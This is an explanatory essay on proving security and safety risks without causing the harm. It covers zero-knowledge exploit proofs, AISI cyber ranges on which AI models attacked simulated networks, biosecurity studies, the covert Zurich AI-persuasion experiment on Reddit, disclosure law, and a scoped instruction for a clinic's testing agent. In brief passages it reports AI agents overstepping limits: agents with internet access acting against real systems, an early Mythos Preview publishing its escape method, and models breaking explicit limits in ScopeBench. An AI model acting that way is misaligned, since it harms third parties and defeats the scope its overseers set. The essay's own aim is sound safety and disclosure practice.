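Later projects applied the idea to smart contracts. RISC Zero's *Revolutionizing DeFi Security* describes an early zkPoEX prototype that proved one simple type of exploit. The version zkoranges documents starts from the recorded state of a real blockchain and runs a single transaction on the prover's computer. The proof shows that the transaction would have produced a stated result, such as a fall in somebody's balance. Zkoranges calls these proofs "counterfactual" because nobody sends the transaction to the live blockchain.

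Such proofs can be very small. According to Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh, one common method produces a proof of 128 to 192 bytes, about the length of a written sentence, for a computation with 1 million to 17 million equations. Producing the proof takes far more work than checking it.

The proof hides the method, but it doesn't show what would happen on a live system. Zkoranges lists several gaps:

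- The verifier has to check separately that the starting state belongs to the real blockchain.
- The prover can give the imaginary attacker extra money, unless the statement rules this out.
- The proof covers one transaction, so it can't represent an attack that takes several.
- A successful transaction isn't necessarily a theft. The statement has to describe a result that only an attack would produce.

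Even a well-chosen statement doesn't show whether the contract's owner would have stopped the attack, or whether other people's transactions would have been processed first.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google's quantum computing researchers estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. They kept the key procedure secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had a procedure of a stated size which gave correct answers on most inputs. The proof supported their estimate of what an attack would require, although no existing quantum computer could carry one out.

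### How a valid proof can still mislead

Two weeks after Google published its proof, Trail of Bits forged one that appeared to beat it. According to the forged proof, the procedure used a particularly resource-intensive operation zero times, compared with 2.1 million times in the Google version that used it least. The true number was almost 6 million. Trail of Bits had exploited bugs in Google's program for checking the procedure, so Google's verification software accepted the forgery. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims.

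The cryptography had correctly proved that the checking program ran and approved the secret procedure, but the program itself was wrong. As with a 128-bit marker, where the chance of a lucky guess is negligible, the main doubt comes from something other than chance. A verifier who calculated a likelihood ratio from the mathematical error rate alone would be far too confident.

Errors can enter at other points too. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) tested six systems that produce such proofs and found eleven bugs in three of them. One bug, in a system that experts had already audited, earned a $50,000 reward. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) warns that a fault in the compiler, the software that translates source code for a computer, can lead to a valid proof about a program the developer never wrote. It also describes a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost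 the payment service Payy about $1.9 million. Payy's own circuit was correct, but the proof software underneath it had a bug.

The secret may not last either. Craig Gidney, who discovered Google's hidden procedure, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that a French researcher matched it about two months after the proof appeared, partly by reading the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney believes that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem and assures them that an answer exists. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney now favours publishing such results openly.

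### Comparing the substitutes

| Substitute | Strength of evidence | Harm | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker in a test account | Strong for access, weak for extent | Very small | The method, but no real data |
| Harmless payload | Strong for the harmless action, weaker for a damaging one | Small, unless delivering it disrupts the system | The method |
| Crash on a private copy | Strong for a bug, weak for its use in an attack | None to the live system | The input that causes the crash |
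| Attack on a simulated copy | Strong for the copy, including severity; for the live system, it depends on how closely the two match | None, if the copy holds no private data | The method and the possible losses |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Strong for the exact statement, if the checking software is sound | None, if the prover found the exploit on a private copy | The statement, the existence of a method and usually who has it |

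A marker is the best choice for the clinic. The clinic owns the website and needs to know the method in order to repair it, but a zero-knowledge proof would hide the method. Such a proof is more useful when the finder doesn't yet trust the recipient, or wants to warn the public before a repair is ready. The people making the repair will still need the details. Trail of Bits argues that a proof can show them the repair is important but can't replace eventual disclosure.

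## When harmless evidence does not settle the question

Markers and private copies work well when the claim is about one weakness in one piece of software. They leave more doubt when the harm takes many steps or depends on how people behave.

Suppose the clinic worries more about a shutdown than about leaked records: an intruder might start with a patient's login and, in five steps, shut down every computer in the building. The clinic can't allow a full rehearsal on a working day, so the agent demonstrates each step separately on spare equipment.

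### From separate steps to the whole chain

Suppose each of the five steps works in 90% of attempts. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the whole chain works 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. Otherwise, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if all five steps fail on the same attempts, for example whenever one server is busy, and 50% if they always fail on different attempts, because each step then causes a separate 10% of attempts to fail.

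For steps with failure rates f₁ to fₙ, the limits are:

1 − (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) ≤ P(the whole chain works) ≤ 1 − (the largest f)

The lower limit falls quickly to zero and stops there. With ten steps at 90% each, the range runs from 0% to 90%, so the clinic learns very little from it.

Even this range assumes that each step keeps its success rate when it becomes part of a chain. A tester who demonstrates the third step alone usually sets up the conditions it needs, perhaps by giving the agent a password that the second step should have produced. In a real attack, the second step might produce a less useful password or set off an alarm. The agent can reduce this doubt without running the whole attack by starting each test from whatever the previous step left behind.

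A moderate success rate for the whole chain isn't necessarily reassuring, either. An intruder with a 59% chance of success per attempt has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, as long as the failures don't alert anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, used to rely on adapted capture-the-flag challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these challenges were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI now also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

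One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of them on average and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. The steps come in sequence, so a run that gets stuck at one step also misses every step after it. The average therefore can't be treated as an independent 69% chance at each step, which would imply a complete success only about once in 160,000 attempts. A model with a 96% chance of passing each step it reached would finish about three runs in ten, while averaging only about 18 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

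Testers can also score parts and wholes differently. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that this OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 short, separate challenges at least once and averaged 59% on scenarios that required a full attack. The gap probably overstates the difficulty of joining the steps, because one success in several attempts earned full credit on the challenges but not on the scenarios.

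### A complete attack on a simulated company

Running the whole chain in a simulation removes doubt about whether the agent can join the steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a test on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, which simulates the network of an invented company. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it did not do so in this one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

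GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The five hours in the headline refers to its fastest run.

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would get twelve in a row about one time in twenty. But for most decisions 78% is already alarming, and another hundred runs on the same range would add little. The larger doubt is how closely the range resembles a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the main differences, some of which make the range easier to attack than a real company and some harder.

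| Condition in the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No security team was watching | Made the attack easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Made the attack easier |
| The models had no internet access | Made the attack harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Showed what the models can do, but not what an ordinary user could get them to do |

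The missing security team probably matters most. An attack on a defended company must also go unnoticed for long enough, and runs on an undefended range can't measure that, however many there are. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' skill, since they might do more with better tools or more time, but it doesn't show that they would succeed at least as often against a defended network.

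AISI could reduce this doubt by adding defenders who know they are taking part in an exercise. It already plans to run separate tests in which agents start from outside or with an existing foothold, which will show how much the setup error helped. Other kinds of realism are riskier. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI gave agents internet access in an earlier test to mirror an attacker's tools. The agents used that access to act against real systems.

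### Three partial tests of one biological risk

Some harms are too dangerous to rehearse in full, even in isolation. Anyone who made a pandemic virus to prove it was possible would create the danger they wanted to warn about. Researchers have instead separately tested some of the obstacles to making one.

One obstacle is that companies selling made-to-order DNA may refuse a dangerous order. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. This was strong evidence that the checks could fail across most of the industry. It didn't show that a malicious buyer could have made a virus from the fragments, and the researchers didn't need to make one to prove their point about the suppliers.

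In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins, then tested whether four screening programs recognised the new versions. The programs missed many of them. After several developers updated their software, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so they had to predict which ones would be harmful, but their evidence was enough to justify repairing the software.

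The third obstacle is practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

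The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some partial measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of it succeeded at one of the central tasks, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

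The main result is only weak evidence that AI gives novices no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (β = 0.64). If the researchers used the usual 5% significance level, they were only about 1.5 times as likely to find no significant difference if AI had no effect as if it doubled the odds. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

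Multiplying the results of these three studies would not give the chance of a complete attack. Hong and colleagues gave participants their materials, so the trial didn't test whether they could have bought them. The researchers also simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to join the tasks into a continuous project. The finding that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the fragments measures the industry's checks, not a buyer's skill. The studies do suggest that obtaining the fragments was a weaker obstacle at the time than completing the central tasks, which only about one novice in seventeen managed.

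### A safer topic in place of a dangerous one

A demonstrator can also replace the dangerous subject with a milder one. CivAI is a non-profit that demonstrates AI risks to the public and policymakers. Its interactive web page *How Far Will AI Go?* shows AI models giving step-by-step instructions for bad behaviour, such as hiding an affair with a coworker. CivAI chose topics that are "unethical, but not meaningfully dangerous or illegal".

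This proves that a model will help someone deceive their partner. It gives much weaker support to the page's broader claim that publicly available AI can enable dangerous activities. AI companies train their models to be more careful about bombs than about affairs, so a model with strong safeguards against weapons requests might still answer the milder question. If well-protected and poorly protected models are almost equally likely to answer, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the demonstration hardly changes the odds that the model is poorly protected.

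The substitute also doesn't show whether a model's dangerous instructions would be accurate. Most adults can judge whether advice about hiding an affair makes sense, but dangerous technical instructions could sound just as confident and be useless. CivAI partly addresses this with real cases, including that of an army veteran who asked a popular AI system about explosives before a bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025. That case shows that a model gave some help with a dangerous plan, but not how much difference the help made.

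### When the demonstration is the use

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change the minds of people who didn't know they were talking to AI. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta".

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes how the experiment worked:

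1. A program selected new posts and assigned each one at random to one of three methods.
2. In the first method, AI models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier posts. In the third, the team used a model trained on replies that had previously earned deltas.
3. The models wrote 16 possible replies, and an AI judge picked the best.
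4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an account that appeared to belong to a person posted it.

The first two methods earned deltas for 17% and 18% of replies, and the third for 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary human replies. By The Decoder's count, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

The team warned that malicious actors could use AI to sway public opinion. Yet each delta in the experiment came from a real person whose view a disguised AI account had changed or seriously challenged. Persuading these people was both the evidence and the harm, so the researchers couldn't collect more evidence without causing more harm. According to iAfrica, the team also falsely told the models in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

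The researchers had a scientific reason for secrecy. Earlier experiments mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, and such people may react differently from someone reading a forum at home. But in the secret experiment, the team had to discard more than half of the 1,061 posts it commented on because they were later deleted. The forum's users had also asked for counterarguments, so their reactions are a poor guide to how voters would respond to unwanted propaganda.

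Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* adds that Reddit's chief legal officer called the work "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and that the researchers agreed not to publish the results.

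Researchers could have studied the same forum with less harm. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that the moderators, who had helped more than a dozen research teams, cited an OpenAI experiment on an offline archive of the discussions as acceptable. An archive can provide realistic arguments for consenting readers to judge, though it can't show how the original author would have reacted to a new reply.

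### Whether only the real event will convince people

The Zurich team argued, as CertiK did in defending its large withdrawals from Kraken, that a milder test would have missed something important about the real event. A broader version of this argument is that decision-makers discount anything less than the real event, so a cautious demonstration achieves nothing.

The response to the cyber-range result counts against the broader version. Within a day of AISI's announcement, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their defences, although the company attacked in the test was imaginary. Software makers had acted earlier. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported in September that they had been releasing patches at record rates since a warning from intelligence agencies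 in June, even though nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

These are organisations with security experts, and a small clinic's manager might be harder to convince. But another problem with waiting for a real event is that it may prove something else. In November, the NCSC did report a marked rise in attacks that used AI. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. The attacks showed that criminals could use cheap AI tools to exploit familiar mistakes faster. They didn't show whether a model could find its own way into a well-designed network, which was what AISI had tested.

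The opposing view, that nobody should make a demonstration that requires the harm, would forbid the clinic's option C if taken literally, since reading one patient's record is a small case of that harm. Under a more workable rule, the decision would depend on whether the people who bear the harm, or someone accountable to them, have agreed to it, and on how bad the harm could become. The clinic answers to its patients and could limit the test to one record. The forum's users and moderators had no chance to refuse, because they learned of the experiment only after it ended. For a pandemic virus, no one could give permission on behalf of everyone at risk.

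This rule will leave some true claims unproved, and people may prepare too little for them. That drawback is easier to accept when other evidence can support the same decision.

### What to do when proof would require the harm

**A smaller experiment is sometimes enough.** To tell whether AI replies succeeded 17% of the time or 3%, the Zurich team would have needed about 20 to 30 posts on average, using Wald's sequential test with 5% error rates. Comparing three methods takes more posts, but answering the first question didn't require commenting on 1,061. A smaller experiment would have deceived fewer people, but still without permission. Scaling down also doesn't help when a single success could spread, as with a virus.

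Researchers should ask participants for consent. Everyone in the laboratory trial agreed to take part, received safety training and could withdraw. Consent is harder to get when a test depends on people not knowing they are talking to an AI, but volunteers can still give partial consent. Researchers could tell them that some replies over the next three months will come from AI, without revealing which ones, and explain everything at the end. The volunteers might be more suspicious than usual, so the result would probably understate how persuasive the AI could be.

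**Asking experts** does no direct harm, but their judgment can be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The experts had underestimated how hard the work was for beginners. They expected the AI group to succeed about 2.3 times as often as the internet group, a ratio still within the trial's wide margin of error, so the results are stronger evidence against their predicted success rates than against their view that AI would help. It would be sensible to record such predictions beforehand and compare them with any partial results.

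**A developer can state the uncertainty and act on it.** While testing Astra before its release, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capability. It strengthened its safeguards without waiting for a firmer answer. This reverses the usual burden of proof. The company has to show that the danger is absent before it relaxes the safeguards, so nobody has to prove the danger by causing harm.

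The clinic's agent should likewise report that each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, that the whole chain would work 50% to 90% of the time if those rates held, and that it didn't run the chain. If the clinic would repair its network whether the chain worked 50% or 90% of the time, it has no reason to ask for the full attack.

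## Writing limits into the instruction

Once the clinic has chosen a claim and a kind of evidence, it has to write down what the agent may do to get that evidence. People who test other organisations' systems already work under such written limits.

### The standard rules for human testers

An organisation that welcomes reports from outside testers usually publishes a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what they may test, how, and where to send the results. US civilian federal agencies must have one, and the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, supplies the wording. CISA uses almost the same text in its own *Vulnerability disclosure policy* for the service that registers .gov addresses.

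The template allows exploits only "to the extent necessary to confirm a vulnerability's presence". More specific limits follow, but each leaves a question unanswered when applied to the clinic.

| Rule in the template | What it prevents at the clinic | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only as far as needed to confirm the vulnerability | Opening more records after the first success | Whether confirmation takes a real record |
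| Don't compromise data or take it away | Saving a patient's record | Whether reading a record on screen "compromises" it |
| Don't set up lasting command-line access | Installing a way back into the server | Keeping a login session open |
| Don't use the exploit to move to other systems | Entering the billing system through the records site | Where one system ends, if the two share a database |
| Don't impair the system, deceive staff or test the premises | Crashing the site or tricking a receptionist | How many requests are too many |

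The first rule also limits what a tester can claim. A tester may confirm that a weakness exists but may not measure how reliably it can be exploited or how many people it affects. CISA still asks for a description of the potential impact. A tester can meet both requirements by demonstrating one small success and explaining what an attacker might do with it.

Testers must stop and notify the agency once they have established the vulnerability or come across any sensitive data. Coming across sensitive data can end a test before the tester has established the vulnerability. If an error message at the clinic showed a real patient's name, the agent would have to stop, even if it had not read a record. The clinic might lose some evidence, but it could decide for itself whether the test should continue.

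### Wide permission to look, narrow permission to exploit

In July 2026, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts published advice for companies that write these policies. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends the widest possible scope, because real attackers ignore arbitrary boundaries such as a list of permitted network addresses. But it keeps the old rule that testers should exploit a weakness only as much as they need to confirm it.

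The guidance suggests banning actions such as copying or editing data, changing the system and accessing it repeatedly. If the clinic copied this list without exceptions, it would rule out some of the least harmful ways to gather evidence. An agent couldn't change a comment in a test patient's file to prove it could alter records, and it couldn't make the repeated attempts needed to measure reliability. The clinic should decide what evidence it wants before it writes the prohibitions.

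The advice on scope also suits people better than AI agents. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that a traditional testing tool's possible actions can all be listed, whereas an agent's actions are hard to predict and its impact is open-ended. They want designers to prevent agents from taking data or carrying out malicious operations unless a human has explicitly authorised it. If an agent is searching for unknown weaknesses, a narrow scope may keep it from looking in the right place. The clinic has one specific claim to test, so it loses little by listing the few actions it will allow.

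Medical records need further rules. In the Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017), US government lawyers suggest several that an organisation could adopt for sensitive data:

- Testers may not save, transfer or reopen the data after they first discover it.
- They may view it only as far as they need to identify the weakness, and may not keep it.
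- They may use what they learn only for reporting the weakness.

An organisation that stops testers from keeping data also has to accept proof that contains none. The framework suggests a written description or a screenshot. For the clinic, a screenshot of a real record would be another copy of it, so the screenshot should show a marker instead. A written description reveals less, but the clinic would need to check it against the website's logs.

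The framework also advises organisations to name people who have the authority to say what the policy allows, and to explain what a tester may do while waiting for their answer. It warns that an organisation may not be able to authorise tests on every system it uses. If the clinic rents its servers from a cloud company, it should check that its contract allows the test.

### What the law treats as necessary

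A tester who has no written permission, or who exceeds it, may have to rely on the law for protection. Under a charging policy last updated in May 2022, in the US Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* guidance, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. To qualify, the tester must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a weakness, in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and must use the results mainly to improve security.

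This policy has no explicit necessity test and gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court. In one of its examples, prosecutors may still charge a person who is authorised to use only their own account on a web service but opens somebody else's, which is uncomfortably close to the clinic's option C. A well-meaning tester might escape prosecution, but written permission from the clinic would be much safer.

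Belgium has a legal exemption with more detailed conditions. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium explains that, under the country's law of April 2024, testers may do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify a vulnerability and report it. If a small demonstration is possible, they may not extend the research or see how far into the system they can get. They have 24 hours to send a first notice and 72 hours to send a full one. Unauthorised access and copying data can be proportionate, depending on the context, but stealing passwords or deleting data generally is not. The Belgian rules may therefore allow some actions that CISA's template forbids, but a tester can't be sure beforehand whether a court will find a particular action proportionate.

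Dutch prosecutors (the Openbaar Ministerie) ask three questions, according to Privacy-Web's summary: whether the tester served a substantial social interest, whether they went further than necessary, and whether a less intrusive route was available. *Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden bij de OM-beleidsbrief Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2020) describes how courts answered these questions in three cases. All three courts accepted that the defendant had served the public interest but found that he had gone too far.

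| What the defendant did | What the court considered excessive |
|---|---|
| Used a login he had overheard to view medical files on two days, and printed some | One or two files would have been enough |
| Viewed a few people's payment details by hand, then wrote a script that copied the details of 80,000 | He could have stopped at the first few and left the owner to investigate the extent |
| Entered a hospital's system on several days, gaining access to the details of 496,064 patients | He logged in again after proving and reporting the flaw, and searched for a famous person |

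The first ruling is useful to the clinic because it gives a specific number for what is "necessary" with medical files. In the second, the court distinguished between proving a weakness and measuring its extent, as the clinic has to do in its claim. In the third case, the number of records was only part of the problem. Even a single return visit would have been unnecessary, since the tester had already made his point.

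Portugal's exemption took effect in April 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports that the exemption covers only actions that are proportionate and strictly limited to finding vulnerabilities or improving security. Testers may not break data protection law, seek an economic advantage or copy data without authorisation, and they must delete what they obtained within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed. Option C would probably be risky under these conditions, but reading a marker should be much easier to defend.

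The Dutch prosecution service acknowledges that ethical hackers find these judgements hard, partly because they have to make several decisions in a short time. An AI agent may make hundreds in an hour. The clinic should therefore decide what is necessary before the test, when a person has time to think.

### Two disputes about going too far

In October 2015, the security researcher Wes Wineberg found that he could run his own commands on a server belonging to Instagram, which Facebook owned. He reported the flaw through Facebook's reward program. He also copied the server's list of employee accounts and cracked about a dozen weak passwords. He then used a key on the server to get a second key, which opened much of Instagram's private online storage. He downloaded some of the contents, including source code and secret keys, but says he avoided users' data. He reported the storage problem in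 December, more than a month after he reported the first flaw.

Facebook paid Wineberg $2,500 for the first flaw and objected to the rest. Its chief security officer, Alex Stamos, argued that taking the data was unauthorised and unethical, and that it did nothing to help the company understand the underlying problem. Stamos also phoned the head of Synack, a security company that Wineberg did contract work for. Wineberg took the call as a threat, but Stamos denied threatening legal action.

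Wineberg replied that Facebook's published rules didn't forbid what he had done. He also argued that the weak passwords and powerful keys were separate weaknesses, and that reporting only the passwords would have hidden how serious the situation was. Both points have some merit. A company that pays according to severity gives testers a reason to keep going, and the word "necessary" doesn't limit a tester much if each new discovery counts as a new claim.

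But by the time Wineberg found the key, he no longer needed to use it. He could have reported where it was and asked Facebook to check what it opened. Facebook could have done that without anyone downloading its files, just as the owner of the 80,000 records could have counted them. CISA's template would have ruled out using the key more clearly, since it forbids both taking data and moving to other systems.

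In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into Linux, the widely used free operating system, by disguising them as improvements. Using false names, they emailed a few small proposed code changes, called patches, to the maintainers of its core. The flawed patches fixed a minor fault but would have introduced a more serious one. Wu and Lu said that whenever a maintainer approved one, they immediately pointed out the problem and supplied a correct version.

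Wu and Lu described the experiment in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*. In April 2021, after another member of the group sent a new batch of dubious patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting the university's contributions. Developers then rechecked more than 400 of its earlier patches and found most were sound. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper.

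The researchers had a reasonable argument for secrecy, because maintainers who expected a trick would have read the patches more carefully. They also kept the test small and tried to make sure that no flawed code entered Linux. If the only rule had been to do no more than necessary, they might have met it. But the maintainers complained that nobody had asked them. The researchers had used the maintainers' time and trust for an experiment, and the recheck took far more work than the patches themselves.

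Wu and Lu could have asked someone in charge of the project to approve a secret test, as a company's managers may approve sending fake phishing emails to staff. The other maintainers still wouldn't have known, but someone accountable to them could have refused or set limits. Wineberg was invited to test but went too far, while Wu and Lu took only a few steps but had no invitation. An instruction needs to limit how far an agent may go and require permission for even a small test.

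### What AI developers ask of their models

An AI agent also has general guidance from its developer. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, has included a passage on autonomous work since September 2025. Under that passage, the model and the people it works for should agree on a scope of autonomy, including which subgoals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The scope also needs a time or condition at which the model stops unless somebody renews its permission. Within that scope, the model should prefer methods that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse.

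The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on the model's judgement during the task. Claude should take particular care before a destructive action, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile then. If it can't complete a task within the limits, it may simply report this. It should also avoid reasoning its way to the conclusion that a safeguard doesn't apply or that a situation isn't real.

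OpenAI's approach is easier to check because the clinic can compare what the agent did with the agreed scope. Anthropic's may be more useful in situations nobody foresaw. The agent can't learn from either document whether the clinic will accept a marker as proof or which patient accounts are real. An early version of Mythos Preview published its escape method despite general guidance, and several models in ScopeBench broke explicit limits in their instructions. Clear instructions prevent misunderstandings, but they work best alongside technical controls that block forbidden actions.

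### An instruction for the clinic

Before the test, the clinic creates two test patients and stores a marker in the second one's record. It gives the agent a login for Test Patient 1 only, together with the record number of Test Patient 2. The instruction could then read as follows:

> 1. **Claim.** Test whether a person logged in as an ordinary patient can read at least one other person's record. Do not test how many records are open or look for other weaknesses.
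> 2. **Proof.** We will accept the claim if you return the marker from Test Patient 2's record and our logs show that you read it while logged in as Test Patient 1. We do not need stronger evidence.
> 3. **Permitted actions.** You may log in to the patient website as Test Patient 1 and request that patient's record. You may also request Test Patient 2's record, using the number we have given you. You may vary the form of the request, but make no more than 22 requests for Test Patient 2's record.
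> 4. **Forbidden actions.** Do nothing that clause 3 does not permit. In particular, do not guess record numbers, open real patients' records, change or delete data, use any password or key you find, enter another system, contact staff or patients except as clause 6 allows, or publish anything. These limits apply even if they prevent you from completing the test.
> 5. **Stopping.** Stop testing as soon as you have the marker, see any real patient's information, notice that the site has slowed down or failed, reach 22 requests, or have worked for one hour.
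> 6. **Uncertainty.** If you are unsure about an action, do not take it. Ask the clinic's security manager through the contact form provided, and send nothing to the website while you wait. If you have no answer after 30 minutes, end the test.
> 7. **Clean-up.** Log out and delete any saved pages from your workspace. Keep your record of the requests you made. Do not alter the website's logs. Tell us about anything you could not undo.
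> 8. **Report.** Within one hour of stopping, report only to the security manager. State whether you proved the claim, failed to prove it within these limits, or stopped early. Include the marker if you found it, the steps to reproduce the result, every attempt including failures, and any action that broke these rules. Describe the worst harm you think possible, and label it as an estimate. Do not include real patients' information.

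Each clause prevents a different failure:

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent proves that one record is open, then starts counting the others |
| Proof | The agent opens a real record to be more convincing, or the clinic asks for one after seeing the marker |
| Permitted actions | A wrong guess at a record number opens a real patient's file |
| Forbidden actions | The agent finds a key and follows it into another system, as Wineberg did |
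| Stopping | The agent returns after it has proved the claim, as the Dutch hospital's intruder did |
| If unsure | The agent treats an unclear rule or an unanswered question as permission |
| Clean-up | Patient data stays in the agent's files, or the agent erases evidence of its own mistakes |
| Report | The clinic mistakes a failed test for a safe website, or an estimate for a demonstrated harm |

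The agent doesn't get Test Patient 2's password, so it can't read the marker by accidentally logging in to the wrong account. This removes one of the remaining doubts about option B.

The limit of 22 requests is based on the chance of missing a real weakness. If the exploit works on one request in ten and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, which meets the earlier example of β = 0.1. The test could miss a weakness that can be exploited less often. It could also miss one that the agent doesn't know how to exploit, however many requests it makes. The clinic could raise the limit with little risk to patients, because each request is for a test record.

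Clauses 3 and 4 overlap on purpose. A list of forbidden acts can never be complete, so the agent may do only what clause 3 permits. The examples in clause 4 name the tempting actions the clinic can foresee, which makes it harder for the agent to argue that an especially useful action must have been allowed.

If a real record appears by accident, the agent has to stop even though that record might prove the claim. It can report the time and the request without repeating what it saw, and the clinic can confirm the rest from its logs.

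If the agent makes all 22 requests and never gets the marker, the clinic may still worry that the site treats test accounts differently. The clinic could then ask a staff member who is also a patient to volunteer their record, and write a new instruction that adds that one record number to clause 3.

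## Measuring the side effects of an action

The clinic's short list of permitted actions works for testing one narrow claim. An agent looking for any way into the records would need more freedom, so the clinic would have to describe the harm to avoid instead of listing permitted actions.

### Why a list of forbidden acts is never complete

A list of forbidden acts covers only the harms its writer thought of. If a clinic forbids deleting records, an agent could still overwrite them with blanks or lock every doctor out of the system. If the clinic forbids those too, the agent may choose a similar act that is still allowed. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, calls such a substitute the "nearest unblocked neighbor".

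The list also has to grow with the agent's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of an AI told to filter spam. A weak AI can only sort messages, but a very powerful one could stop spam by shutting down the internet. A list of permitted actions is safer, but even a permitted request might crash the clinic's website.

Impact measures penalize an agent for any large change to the world, whatever the change is. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that human values are hard to specify, but a general rule such as "have a low impact" might be easier. An agent that followed it might not do exactly what people wanted, but it could still avoid catastrophes.

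An impact measure tries to calculate harm figures like those assumed for the clinic's options. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

score = task reward − λ × distance from the baseline

The designer has to choose a baseline to compare the world with, a way to measure distance from it, and the penalty weight λ, which sets how heavily impact counts against success.

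### Low impact as a world that looks the same

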